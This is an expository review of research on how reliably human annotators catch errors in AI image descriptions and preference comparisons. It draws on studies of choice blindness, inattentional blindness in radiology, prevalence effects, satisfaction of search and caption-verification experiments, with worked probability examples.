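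*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people who compare AI responses notice when a response they rejected is presented as their choice. Fifty people recruited online each saw 20 pairs of responses from an AI system and picked the better one in each pair. For half of the pairs, they also had to justify their choice on a new page, which showed one response under a heading saying they had selected it. On four of each person's pages, the response was the one they had rejected. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people detected none.

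Wu sorted the 200 justifications by which response they fitted:

| Justification | Number |
|---|---|
| Said that the response shown was not the one chosen | 18 |
| Fitted the response originally chosen | 69 |
| Fitted the response shown | 42 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

In one case in the third group, the participant chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

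The headline figure of 91% undetected is the share of swaps that drew no objection. Some participants noticed but kept quiet; nine people who never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Only 42 justifications, or 21%, clearly defend the wrong response. The 69 that fit the original choice could come from people who half remembered it, as Wu suggests, or from people who didn't read the page and wrote down the reasons they already had in mind. The sorting of the justifications is somewhat rough, because language models did most of it and a second round of review changed 13 of the labels.

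Many of the choices were probably weak. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. Someone who barely prefers one response to another has little reason to remember which one they chose.

Wu's experiment used text and no images. It also removed the side-by-side view, so participants had nothing to compare the displayed response with, whereas annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen. And it tested people's memory for a choice, which is not perception. The result therefore doesn't show that annotators will fail to see that a blue apron isn't green, and 91% is not an estimate of how often they miss errors in captions. (Wu also trained reward models on swapped labels, but those swaps were made by a computer.)

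The experiments do give a reason to doubt annotators' written explanations. The justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. People can also be wrong about their reasons when nobody tricks them. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position. So an annotator's comment that a description "matches the image well" is poor evidence that she checked it. A comment that the wall left of the window is bare is more useful, because somebody else can check it against the image.

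### What confidence ratings are worth

Developers could ask annotators how sure they are and send the doubtful judgements to someone else. Whether this works depends on the calibration and resolution of the ratings. Suppose an annotator judges 80% of claims correctly and says she is 80% sure of every one. Her ratings are perfectly calibrated because they match how often she is right. But she gives the same rating to her mistakes as to her correct answers, so the ratings have no resolution and developers couldn't use them to find the mistakes.

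McAnally, Morris and Best (2017), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, tested ten people on a display like an air traffic controller's. Eight symbols appeared for three seconds, the screen went grey for a quarter of a second, and the symbols came back, sometimes with one changed in shape. The observers said whether a symbol had changed and rated how likely they were to be right. They caught 76% of the changes and were right on 82% of the trials without a change.

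The observers were well calibrated. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 0.20 (the worst possible), they scored 0.015 when a quarter of the trials contained a change and 0.024 when three-quarters did. In a second experiment, they were given a target accuracy and could choose how long to study the display. They allotted their time sensibly, which is encouraging for annotators who have to decide when they have looked long enough.

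Resolution was weaker. The ratings accounted for 18.8% of the variation in whether answers were right when changes were common, and 10.4% when they were rare. The lower figure would roughly fit an annotator who is right about 80% of the time and calls half of her answers "sure" and half "unsure", if she were right 93% of the time when sure and 67% when unsure. In 1,000 answers she would make 200 mistakes, 165 of them while unsure. A colleague who rechecked only the unsure half could catch most of her mistakes, but would miss the 35 she was sure about. With the higher figure, the colleague would miss only about 15.

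Errors are rare when annotators check good models, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. McAnally and colleagues suggest that seeing a change gives people a stronger signal than seeing none. Their observers were more confident on trials with a change than on trials without one, but no more accurate. An annotator who accepts a claim is likewise reporting that she found nothing wrong, so her confidence may be less informative then than when she flags an error. The evidence for this is thin, because the study had only ten observers and another measure of how well confidence tracked accuracy showed no difference between rare and common changes.

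Confidence could be less trustworthy with photographs than with abstract symbols. McAnally and colleagues point out that the symbols took effort to memorise, which might have cancelled out the usual overconfidence because people tend to feel less sure of things that take effort. A photograph of a kitchen is easy to take in, so overconfidence might remain. The researchers also mention an earlier comparison in which people's overall ratings of their own awareness of a situation correlated with their confidence but not with how much they knew. Asking annotators how sure they are of each claim is therefore probably better than asking once about the whole description.

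### Why a fluent description might win confident agreement

None of these experiments tested whether a fluent description makes people surer about a photograph they can still see. The claim that it does is an inference, based partly on the link between effort and confidence. Ortega and colleagues cite a study in which the longer people spent looking for a change, the less confident they were in their ability to detect changes. A well-written description makes checking feel easy. By the time the annotator reaches the calendar, she has gone through more than a dozen claims, most of them true and many of them obvious. If she takes that ease as a sign that she is checking well, she will be confident about the calendar too, even if she hasn't looked at the wall properly.

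The true claims in a description may also make the false ones harder to notice. In the school bus experiment, Loftus mixed five questions about absent things with 40 others so that people would be less likely to notice the false assumptions. A mostly accurate description also mixes false claims with true ones, though no one intends it to. If it says that a calendar hangs next to the window when there is no calendar, it takes the calendar for granted, much as Loftus's more misleading questions took the school bus for granted. The annotator finds the window where the sentence says it is and may feel that she has confirmed the whole sentence.

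The model mentions the calendar and the bread in the same matter-of-fact tone, so the annotator gets no warning from the wording, either. This could look like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when visible evidence contradicts it, but a smoothly written paragraph by a human might have the same effect.

Unlike Loftus's students, the annotator has the photograph in front of her and is paid to find mistakes. That seems enough to prevent a mistake about the apron, since one good look settles its colour regardless of the description. With a calendar on a dark wall, she may look again and still see only a grey, shadowy rectangle that the description identifies as a calendar.

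## Visual search and radiology studies of rare and repeated targets

Radiologists spend years learning to find small abnormalities in ambiguous images, so their mistakes show how far training can go. Hospitals keep the images, so other doctors can later count what the first reader overlooked. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate at 3–5% of examinations. Studies that re-examine old images find errors in about 30% on average, presumably because many of these studies start with patients who turned out to be ill. Radiologists failed to notice the abnormality in 60–80% of errors and misinterpreted it in the rest.

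### Knowing what to look for

Radiologists find much more when they know what to look for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, describes a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Each claim in a description likewise tells an annotator what to look for.

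That knowledge may also lead people to see things that aren't there. Brady cites a study of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of the cases when they read the images blind, and in 75% when they knew the later findings. Some of the difference is probably real improvement, but some may be hindsight, because a reviewer who knows where a tumour grew may mistake a harmless shadow for an early sign of it. Similarly, an annotator who has read about the calendar in a description could mistake a shadowy rectangle for it.

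Radiologists also sometimes trust a written report over the image. Brady reports that Kim and Mansfield classified 1,269 errors discussed at problem-case conferences at a US Army medical centre, and that in 6% of them the radiologist had relied uncritically on an earlier report. The cases weren't a random sample, so the share among all errors may differ.

Many misses seem to be due to chance. When three experienced radiologists reread abdominal scans, they had major disagreements with 32% of their own earlier readings. *Errors in visual search* (2024) reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. If the same is true of annotators, a second annotator will often catch a missed error about something easy to see, such as the colour of an apron. The second annotator is less likely to catch an error about something hard to see,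 such as a calendar on a dark wall, because both may make the same mistake.

### Gorillas in scans

*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists would notice a large, out-of-place object while searching for something else. Twenty-four radiologists looked for small growths called lung nodules in five sets of CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of thin slices. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of 25 people without medical training noticed it either.

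*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a scheme from Kundel and colleagues that uses eye movements to sort misses into three kinds. In a search error, the reader never looks at the target. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it only briefly, and in a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time or repeatedly but still doesn't report it. When clinicians missed nodules in chest X-rays, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. The radiologists who missed the gorilla looked at it for about a third of a second on average, so most of their misses were probably recognition errors.

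People can't easily tell whether they have looked somewhere. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. An annotator's feeling that she has checked part of an image is therefore weak evidence that she did.

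The largest of the medical gorilla studies in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* is an online survey by de Cassai and colleagues. Anaesthesiologists and trainees read five simulated cases of patients awaiting surgery. The chest X-ray in the fifth case had a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart, and 34 of 699 people (4.9%) reported it. More people probably saw it, because the survey only asked at the end whether they had any comments on the final case. Someone who noticed an odd shape and took it for a flaw in the image had little reason to mention it.

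Radiologists also miss real abnormalities when they are looking for something else. Williams and colleagues had 50 radiologists search seven chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule. Similarly, an annotator checking a description of a kitchen may not notice that it omits a child if everything it mentions is on the other side of the room.

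*Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews 14 papers and finds reasons to doubt that any of them measured inattentional blindness cleanly. For instance, a doctor who spots one odd thing may start looking for others, and radiologists know that they should report unexpected findings. The reviewers accept that clinicians missed important things but doubt that those things were wholly unexpected. Errors aren't wholly unexpected to an annotator who is looking for them, either.

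The gorilla is a poor substitute for a model's mistake, which can involve something as plausible as a calendar on a kitchen wall. Wu and Wolfe mention radiologists' objection that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a nodule can plausibly turn up while they are looking for pneumonia. Scans also differ from everyday photographs. Anyone can recognise most objects in a photograph by their colours and familiar shapes, and there is no stack of slices to scroll through.

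### A sentence that doesn't belong

An experiment with written reports is closer to the annotator's search through the text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 non-radiologist physicians four radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities in them. One report had an extra sentence between remarks about the bones and the spine. For 46 physicians, it was a normal eye examination finding unrelated to the scan. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink.

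Thirty-three of the 44 physicians (75%) noticed the television quote, but only 10 of the 46 (22%) noticed the eye examination. A typical hallucination resembles the eye examination because its vocabulary suits the subject even though it doesn't belong where it appears. An annotator would presumably stop at a sentence about a glacier in the kitchen, but a mention of a calendar that isn't in the image would not stand out in the same way.

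The 22% figure probably understates how often physicians noticed the extra sentence. Their task was to describe abnormalities, so some may have noticed the sentence but left it out of their answers because it described healthy pupils. They also had no scan to compare with the report. People who tested the materials beforehand easily found the extra sentences once Kates and colleagues told them to look for inserted text.

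### Whether expertise helps

Experts are better at the task they have trained for, but it's less clear that they notice more of what they aren't looking for. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined data from 1,153 people in 14 samples. The unexpected item was missed by 62% of novices and 56% of experts. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28), so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a small disadvantage.

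Individual studies differ widely from the average, with experts sometimes noticing more than novices and sometimes less. In a simulated traffic stop, 50 of 75 experienced police officers noticed a pistol on the dashboard, compared with 42 of 100 trainees. But when anaesthesiologists and medical students watched a video of an operation, 13 of 31 anaesthesiologists noticed the patient's head moving, compared with 38 of 46 students.

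Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that expertise can make people miss more. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched, with no time limit. In the last pair, one print contained a gorilla. When it was small and near the edge, 6 of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be chance. When it covered most of the print, 2 of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices. Yet the analysts judged 93% of all pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the novices, and spent about twice as long as the novices on the pair with the gorilla.

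Robson and Tangen drew the large gorilla as thickened ridges, which resemble the effects of pressing the finger harder. Fingerprint analysts learn to ignore those effects because they don't help identify anyone, whereas police officers learn to watch for guns. These results fit together if experts mainly learn what deserves attention. However, the fingerprint groups were small, and the difference for the large gorilla was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned it unprompted.

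Experts also learn to skip areas where targets are unlikely. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules. An experienced annotator may likewise learn that models miscount fruit and describe nonexistent objects in shadows, and check those claims most carefully. This should make her faster and more accurate until a new model makes a different kind of mistake.

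Developers could also hire annotators with better attention. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that tests of attention and memory predict how well people do when they know what might appear. But a meta-analysis of 74 samples found that such tests hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. Selecting annotators by these tests is therefore more likely to help with errors the instructions describe than with errors nobody thought of.

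### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found that observers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). This matters for annotation because better models produce fewer errors for annotators to find.

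The main cause is a change in people's criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. These standard deviations measure how results vary, so the 1.80 can't be added directly to the criterion c. It may also be too high, because small studies tended to report larger shifts.

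The change makes sense for an annotator who wants to be right as often as possible. A faint feeling that something is off is a fair reason to flag a claim when 15% of claims are false, but when only 2% are false, the same feeling is much more likely to be a false alarm.

The annotator in the earlier example caught 70% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones, which gave her a d′ of 1.8 and a c of 0.38. If sensitivity stayed the same in Wolfe's experiment, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that c rose by about 0.95. Her prevalence falls less steeply, from 15% to 2%, so suppose that her c rises by 0.5. These are the results for 1,000 claims:

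| | False claims | Caught | Missed | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% false | 150 | 105 | 45 | 85 |
| 2% false, same criterion | 20 | 14 | 6 | 98 |
| 2% false, stricter criterion | 20 | 10 | 10 | 37 |

With the stricter criterion, she misses half of the errors instead of 30%. The number of undetected errors in the checked descriptions still falls from 45 to 10, because the model has improved so much.

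Annotators may not shift this much, because they seldom learn after each claim whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave people feedback after every answer, and suggest that the feedback keeps reminding people how rare targets are. In studies of cancerous blood cells and of driving hazards, people became significantly more reluctant to report a target only when they had feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more things as belonging to the category as examples became rarer. An annotator who hardly ever sees an invented object might likewise start to flag "wooden counter" because the counter could be laminate.

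Radiologists at work don't get immediate feedback either, and they still seem to miss more when cancers are rare. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in the clinic. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that only three or four in every thousand women screened have cancer. The comparison isn't perfect, because only false alarms in the clinic send women for more tests.

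Neither expertise nor unlimited time seems to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in its size between professionals and novices, or between tasks with and without time limits. People with unlimited time may not use it, because they tend to give up sooner when they rarely find anything. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) instead attributes the misses to people's attention drifting when there is little to find. If so, telling annotators to flag more of the claims they doubt won't help much, because they will have missed some errors without feeling any doubt.

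People also tend to miss a rare kind of target when they are searching for a common kind at the same time. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, 12 observers searched simultaneously for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When only a fifth of the targets were category targets, observers missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific objects. The gap disappeared when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. Wada and colleagues found far more errors about objects than about numbers, so annotators who get used to finding invented objects may overlook a wrong number, such as a miscount of the lemons in a bowl.

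### Several errors in one description

Finding one target can make a person less likely to find another in the same image. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, after an early theory that the reader feels satisfied and stops looking. It accounted for 22% of the errors in Kim and Mansfield's collection. It may cause up to a third of certain kinds of radiology error, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

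Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, measured the effect with photographs of forests in which they had hidden faint, half-transparent faces. Participants knew that each photograph contained no face, one face or two, and had 30 seconds per photograph on average. The researchers made three versions of each scene, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both, and compared how often people found the hard one:

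| Participants | Hard face alone | Hard face with an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lay people | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Some earlier studies exaggerated satisfaction of search. They counted only trials on which people found the easy target first, which left out trials on which the hard target happened to be easy enough to find first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, corrected for this, and the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets. Hollingworth and colleagues applied a similar correction to trials on which people found the easy face first. Without satisfaction of search, lay people should have found 55.4% of the hard faces on those trials, but they found 46.2%. Radiologists should have found 66.3%, but they found 47.4%.

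People stopped looking earlier after finding a face. Lay people who missed a hard face searched for 12.8 seconds in total when they had found an easy one in the same photograph, and 16.5 seconds when the photograph contained only the hard face. Those who tended to keep looking longer after finding an easy face showed a smaller effect.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Adamo and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Another theory is that finding one target leads people to look for similar ones. In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. A third theory is that the first target continues to occupy attention and memory. One finding that supports this is that people missed fewer second targets when the first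 disappeared from the screen once found.

In the kitchen description, the green apron is the easy error to spot and the calendar is the hard one. If the annotator only has to say whether the description contains a hallucination, she can stop at the apron and answer correctly. If she has to mark every error, finding the apron could lead her to check the remaining claims less carefully, or to look for other wrong colours instead of wrong counts. The text gives her some protection that a forest photograph doesn't, because it has a clear end and each new claim gives her something specific to look for. It doesn't give her this help with omissions. Once she has noticed that the description leaves out the child, she may stop examining the photograph before she reaches the gas ring burning at the edge.

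The effect could also distort preference labels. Suppose one response gets only the apron's colour wrong, while the other gets it right but invents a calendar and miscounts the lemons. An annotator who sees the wrong colour at once may decide that response is worse and read the other less critically. None of these experiments tested such a choice, but if she does this often, her labels will favour responses with several subtle errors over responses with one obvious error.

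## Experiments in which people check captions against images

By the 1960s, psychologists were timing people as they compared sentences with pictures much simpler than most photographs. Researchers who build caption datasets have since given people photographs and captions with planted errors. In both kinds of experiment, people have to decide whether words are true of an image, which is closer to the annotator's task than spotting gorillas or hidden faces.

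### Comparing a sentence with a picture

In the best-known task, a person reads a sentence such as "star is above plus", looks at a picture of the two symbols, and says whether the sentence is true. Clark and Chase proposed in 1972 that people do this in four stages, according to an abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments. People turn the sentence into simple propositions, turn the picture into the same format, compare the two, and respond. In this model, the total time is the sum of the times each stage takes.

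Carpenter and Just described the comparing stage in more detail in 1975. In their model, the person compares the representations of the sentence and the picture piece by piece, starting with the innermost piece, which describes what is on top. If two pieces don't match, the person marks the mismatch as dealt with and starts again. One mismatch makes the sentence false, and two cancel out. If the picture has the star on top, "Plus is above star" has a mismatch in the innermost piece, which adds one comparison. The word "not" creates a mismatch in an outer layer, which adds four. "Plus is not above star" has both mismatches, so it requires five extra comparisons and is true.

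MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, tested this model on 70 students. Each student read a sentence for as long as they liked and pressed a key, and half a second later the picture replaced it. They had to answer as quickly as they could without making errors. These are the average results, with examples for a picture that has the star on top:

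| Sentence | Example | Extra comparisons predicted | Time to answer (ms) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Star is above plus | 0 | 773 | 7.0% |
| False | Plus is above star | 1 | 972 | 7.9% |
| False, with "not" | Star is not above plus | 4 | 1,195 | 9.8% |
| True, with "not" | Plus is not above star | 5 | 1,172 | 13.2% |

The times rose by about 80 milliseconds per comparison, roughly as the model predicts, although the times for the last two rows were in the reverse of the predicted order. The model fitted most students well, but it did not fit a smaller group who had much better spatial ability. MacLeod and colleagues think this group pictured what the sentence described and compared that picture with the symbols. Two annotators may therefore check the same claim in quite different ways.

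Students accepted 7.9% of the plain false sentences, even though the picture contained only two symbols and they knew what to check. They were hurrying and had to remember the sentence, which was no longer on the screen. If a "false" answer counts as a flag, their d′ was about 2.9 for plain sentences and 2.4 for sentences with "not", and their criterion was close to neutral for both. So negation made them worse at telling true from false, not just more cautious. Most claims in a description are positive, but the instructions for annotators may include negatives. A form that asks annotators to confirm that a description mentions nothing that isn't in the image probably causes mistakes that a plainer question would avoid.

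Comparing takes little time. The students took about 1.6 seconds to read a positive sentence and under a second to judge it. At that speed, an annotator could check the twenty claims about the kitchen in about 50 seconds, but she would need longer because she also has to find the lemons and count them. If she takes several minutes, she spends most of that time searching the image.

In *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures*, Cheng and Huang (1980) found that people encoded a picture faster when it agreed with the sentence they had just read. This fits the experiments with spoken words, in which people did better after a right word than after a wrong one. Some of the extra time for false sentences may therefore go into encoding the picture rather than comparing it with the sentence.

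### Wrong words that readers accept

An annotator can also go wrong before looking at the image, by not taking in what the text says. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. A common explanation, given by Hsu and Kaiser in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, is that people work out the meaning more from what they expect than from the words in front of them.

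Buttner (2002) lists the results of the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson (1981). When a computer showed each question for five seconds, people missed the error in 52.3% of the distorted questions, though there were only four of them. In printed booklets, they missed the error in 35.8% of distorted questions and in 26.5% of distorted statements that they had to judge true or false. The 26.5% figure is the most relevant because judging statements is closer to an annotator's job, and it's still high for people who knew enough to spot the error.

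Some people may notice the wrong name and answer the question they think was meant. The experiment with statements makes this less convincing as a full explanation, because people judging whether a statement is true have less reason to correct it silently. But annotators may well make such silent corrections. Most will rightly accept a description that calls a saucepan a pot.

*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that a hard-to-read font led people to give fewer wrong answers to questions distorted by a wrong name, but also fewer right answers to undistorted questions. Developers would gain little by printing descriptions in such a font, since annotators might also doubt true claims. The result gives some support to the idea that people more readily accept text that is easy to read.

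The Moses illusion depends on people comparing a sentence with their memory, but annotators can compare it with the photograph. The illusion should therefore affect them mainly when they don't look at the photograph. If a description mentions a kettle on the stove and a calendar, they may accept both because they know kitchens often have them.

### One wrong noun per caption

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, tested 738 native English speakers on photographs from MS-COCO, a collection in which each photograph has at least five captions written by people. They made false captions, called foils, by replacing one noun with another of the same broad kind, such as "bird" with "dog". They replaced a noun only if it appeared in more than one of the photograph's captions, and only with something that the collection's labels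 didn't list for that photograph. For each photograph, they kept the foil that a captioning program rated most plausible.

The researchers used 984 pairs of an image and a caption. Each person judged four pairs, and three people judged each pair. They had to say whether the caption was correct and, if not, mark the mistake. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Foils | Original captions |
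|---|---|---|
| All three raters right | 389 (78.90%) | 362 (73.73%) |
| Two right | 77 | 86 |
| One or none right | 27 | 43 |
| Total | 493 | 491 |

The majority was right about 91.24% of the original captions and 94.52% of the foils, so a developer who relied on it would have accepted about one foil in 18. When raters recognised a foil, the majority also marked the right word 97% of the time. Shekhar and colleagues call this nearly perfect. The models of 2017 caught fewer than half of the foils.

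A single rater did somewhat worse than the majority. Individuals caught between 89% and 91% of foils, depending on how many of the 27 badly judged foils had one right answer rather than none. They rejected between 12% and 15% of the original captions. Taking 90% and 13% as typical gives a d′ of 2.4 and a criterion of −0.08, which is almost neutral.

The raters' real sensitivity was probably higher, because some of the original captions were wrong. Shekhar and colleagues found mistakes in almost all the original captions that all three raters had rejected, such as a bicycle being called a motorcycle. Raters also rejected a caption with a typing error, "drown and white dog". According to Shekhar and colleagues, an earlier test by Ding and colleagues had the opposite problem. Its program sometimes produced supposedly false captions that were true of the image, which confused people. Human scores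 on such tests therefore depend partly on whether the captions are labelled correctly.

The raters had an easier job than most annotators in several ways. Each caption was one sentence long and contained at most one planted error. The replaced noun named something that several people had thought worth mentioning, and in the flicker experiments people found changes to such objects fastest. A foil also usually conflicts with something visible. A rater who reads "dog" finds a bird in its place, whereas someone checking for the invented calendar finds only a bare wall and has to decide whether she has looked properly. The foils changed only nouns, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to errors in colour or count.

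Half of the captions were foils, which probably kept raters alert. If foils had been rare and the raters' criterion had risen by about 0.95, as it seems to have in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, each rater would have caught about 63% of foils instead of 90%. The criterion might have risen less, because the raters seem to have received no feedback after each answer, and with only four pairs each they had little chance to learn how common foils were.

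### Mistakes that several raters share

Developers often have three people judge each item and take the majority answer, on the assumption that people's mistakes will cancel out. FOIL's results allow a check on that assumption. Suppose that all foils were equally hard and that raters made mistakes independently. If each rater is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³. Setting this equal to the observed 0.789 gives p = 0.924. The majority should then be right with probability

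p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.984

The raters' mistakes were concentrated on certain foils. The majority judged 94.5% of foils correctly and got 27 wrong, whereas independent raters would have produced about 8 wrong majorities. Independent raters would also be expected to agree unanimously on the wrong answer for about 0.2 foils in the whole set, but Shekhar and colleagues print two examples.

If the researchers assigned raters at random, differences between the foils explain the bunching better than careless raters do, because a careless rater would be no more likely than anyone else to share a foil with another careless rater. For example, suppose that each rater had only a 25% chance of catching the most deceptive 5% of foils and a 94% chance of catching the rest. All three raters would then catch 79.0% of foils and a majority would catch 94.8%, which is close to the real results. Other mixtures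 would fit as well, so the 5% is only an illustration.

Extra raters don't help with foils like these. If each rater has a 25% chance of catching a foil, a majority vote of three catches it 16% of the time and a majority vote of seven only 7%. The larger group would also be more likely to look confident, because most of its members would agree.

The test may be partly to blame for the two foils that fooled everyone. One caption described "blue and banana large birds", where "banana" had replaced "orange". The other said a cat was next to "an opened keyboard" when it was next to an open laptop. Shekhar and colleagues blame vagueness and metaphor. "Banana" can pass for a colour, and a laptop has a keyboard. The raters may have read past the odd word without noticing it, as people do in the Moses illusion, or noticed it and thought it was close enough. It isn't clear from their answers which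 happened, but the difference matters to a developer because better instructions could settle whether a keyboard counts as a laptop but wouldn't make anyone read more carefully.

### How bad different errors seem

An annotator who has found an error still has to decide how much it matters, especially when comparing two responses that both contain errors. Van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, tested how 61 speakers of Chinese judged different errors. For each of seven photographs of people, they wrote four false descriptions, which got the person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour wrong. Each false description differed from the correct one by a single Chinese character. Participants rated all 28 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

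| Error | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "boy" for a man | 50.6 |
| Type of clothing | "coat" for a shirt | 45.9 |
| Gender | "woman" for a man | 41.0 |
| Colour of clothing | "purple" for yellow | 36.5 |

Participants rated descriptions with colour errors significantly lower than those with errors about age or type of clothing, and descriptions with gender errors significantly lower than those with age errors. The other differences could be due to chance. The researchers had expected colour to matter less than the type of clothing, since a shirt's main purpose is to cover someone and the boundaries between colours are vague. They now suspect participants judged colour errors harshly because they were obvious at a glance, and gender errors harshly because gender matters socially.

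Participants always saw the correct description next to the false one, so they didn't have to find the error. Their ratings therefore measure how serious they think an error is, and a low rating for colour doesn't mean that annotators would notice a wrongly coloured apron more often than a miscounted lemon. The experiment also deliberately used very different colours, which should make the errors both easy to find and annoying. Confusing navy with black would presumably be harder to notice and bother people less.

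Participants also disagreed with each other. Average ratings for age and colour errors differ by 14 points, but the effect size implies that only about three quarters of people rated colour errors as worse. Suppose one response wrongly gives the man in the kitchen a green apron and another calls him a boy. If annotators resemble these participants, most will prefer the response with the boy, but a sizeable minority will choose the other even though they noticed both errors.

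Neither group is clearly wrong. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that if quality means how people respond to a text, researchers should weight errors by how much people mind them, but if it means something more objective, human ratings are biased against certain errors. They add that the purpose of the description matters, for instance when a blind person wants to identify a medicine. Their participants could all see the photographs, but a blind user who relies on a description can't tell a glaring error from a subtle one.

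### Several errors in one description

Real captions often contain more than one error. In *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017) checked 1,014 one-sentence captions from a model of that time and found errors in 812 (80%), of which 326 had at least two kinds of error. Even in a short caption, it can be unclear what the error is. If the model writes "a woman in a red shirt" and the photograph shows a woman in a black shirt and a red skirt, the model may have got either the colour or the garment wrong. This ambiguity is one reason a second annotator matched only 55% of the first one's error types.

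The chance of catching every error falls quickly as the number of errors grows. If an annotator catches each error with probability h, independently of the others, she catches all n errors with probability hⁿ and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. The table uses h = 90%, about what a single FOIL rater achieved, and h = 70%, the hit rate of the annotator in the kitchen example.

| Errors in the description | Catches all (90%) | Catches at least one (90%) | Catches all (70%) | Catches at least one (70%) |
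|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% | 34% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | over 99.9% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35% | over 99.9% | 3% | over 99.9% |

Extra errors in a description make an annotator more likely to be right if she only has to say whether it contains a hallucination, but more likely to fail if she has to mark every error so that someone can correct the text. When a description has five errors, an annotator who catches 90% of errors will leave at least one unmarked 41% of the time. If she catches 70%, that rises to 83%.

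She can also misjudge a description by flagging true claims as errors. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, she has a 17% chance of accepting all 17 true claims in the kitchen description. Her chance of judging all 20 claims correctly is about 6%.

Errors differ in difficulty, as the FOIL results suggest, and this makes an annotator less likely to find all of them. Suppose the annotator's average of 70% comes from a 98% chance of catching the green apron, 80% for the lemons and 32% for the calendar. She would then catch all three in 25% of attempts, compared with 34% if she had a 70% chance of catching each. Adding a second annotator also helps less than the average would suggest. If two such annotators check the description separately and pool their flags, they will together catch all three errors 52% of the time, compared with 75% if every error were equally difficult. The calendar accounts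 for nearly all of this shortfall, because both annotators would miss it 46% of the time.

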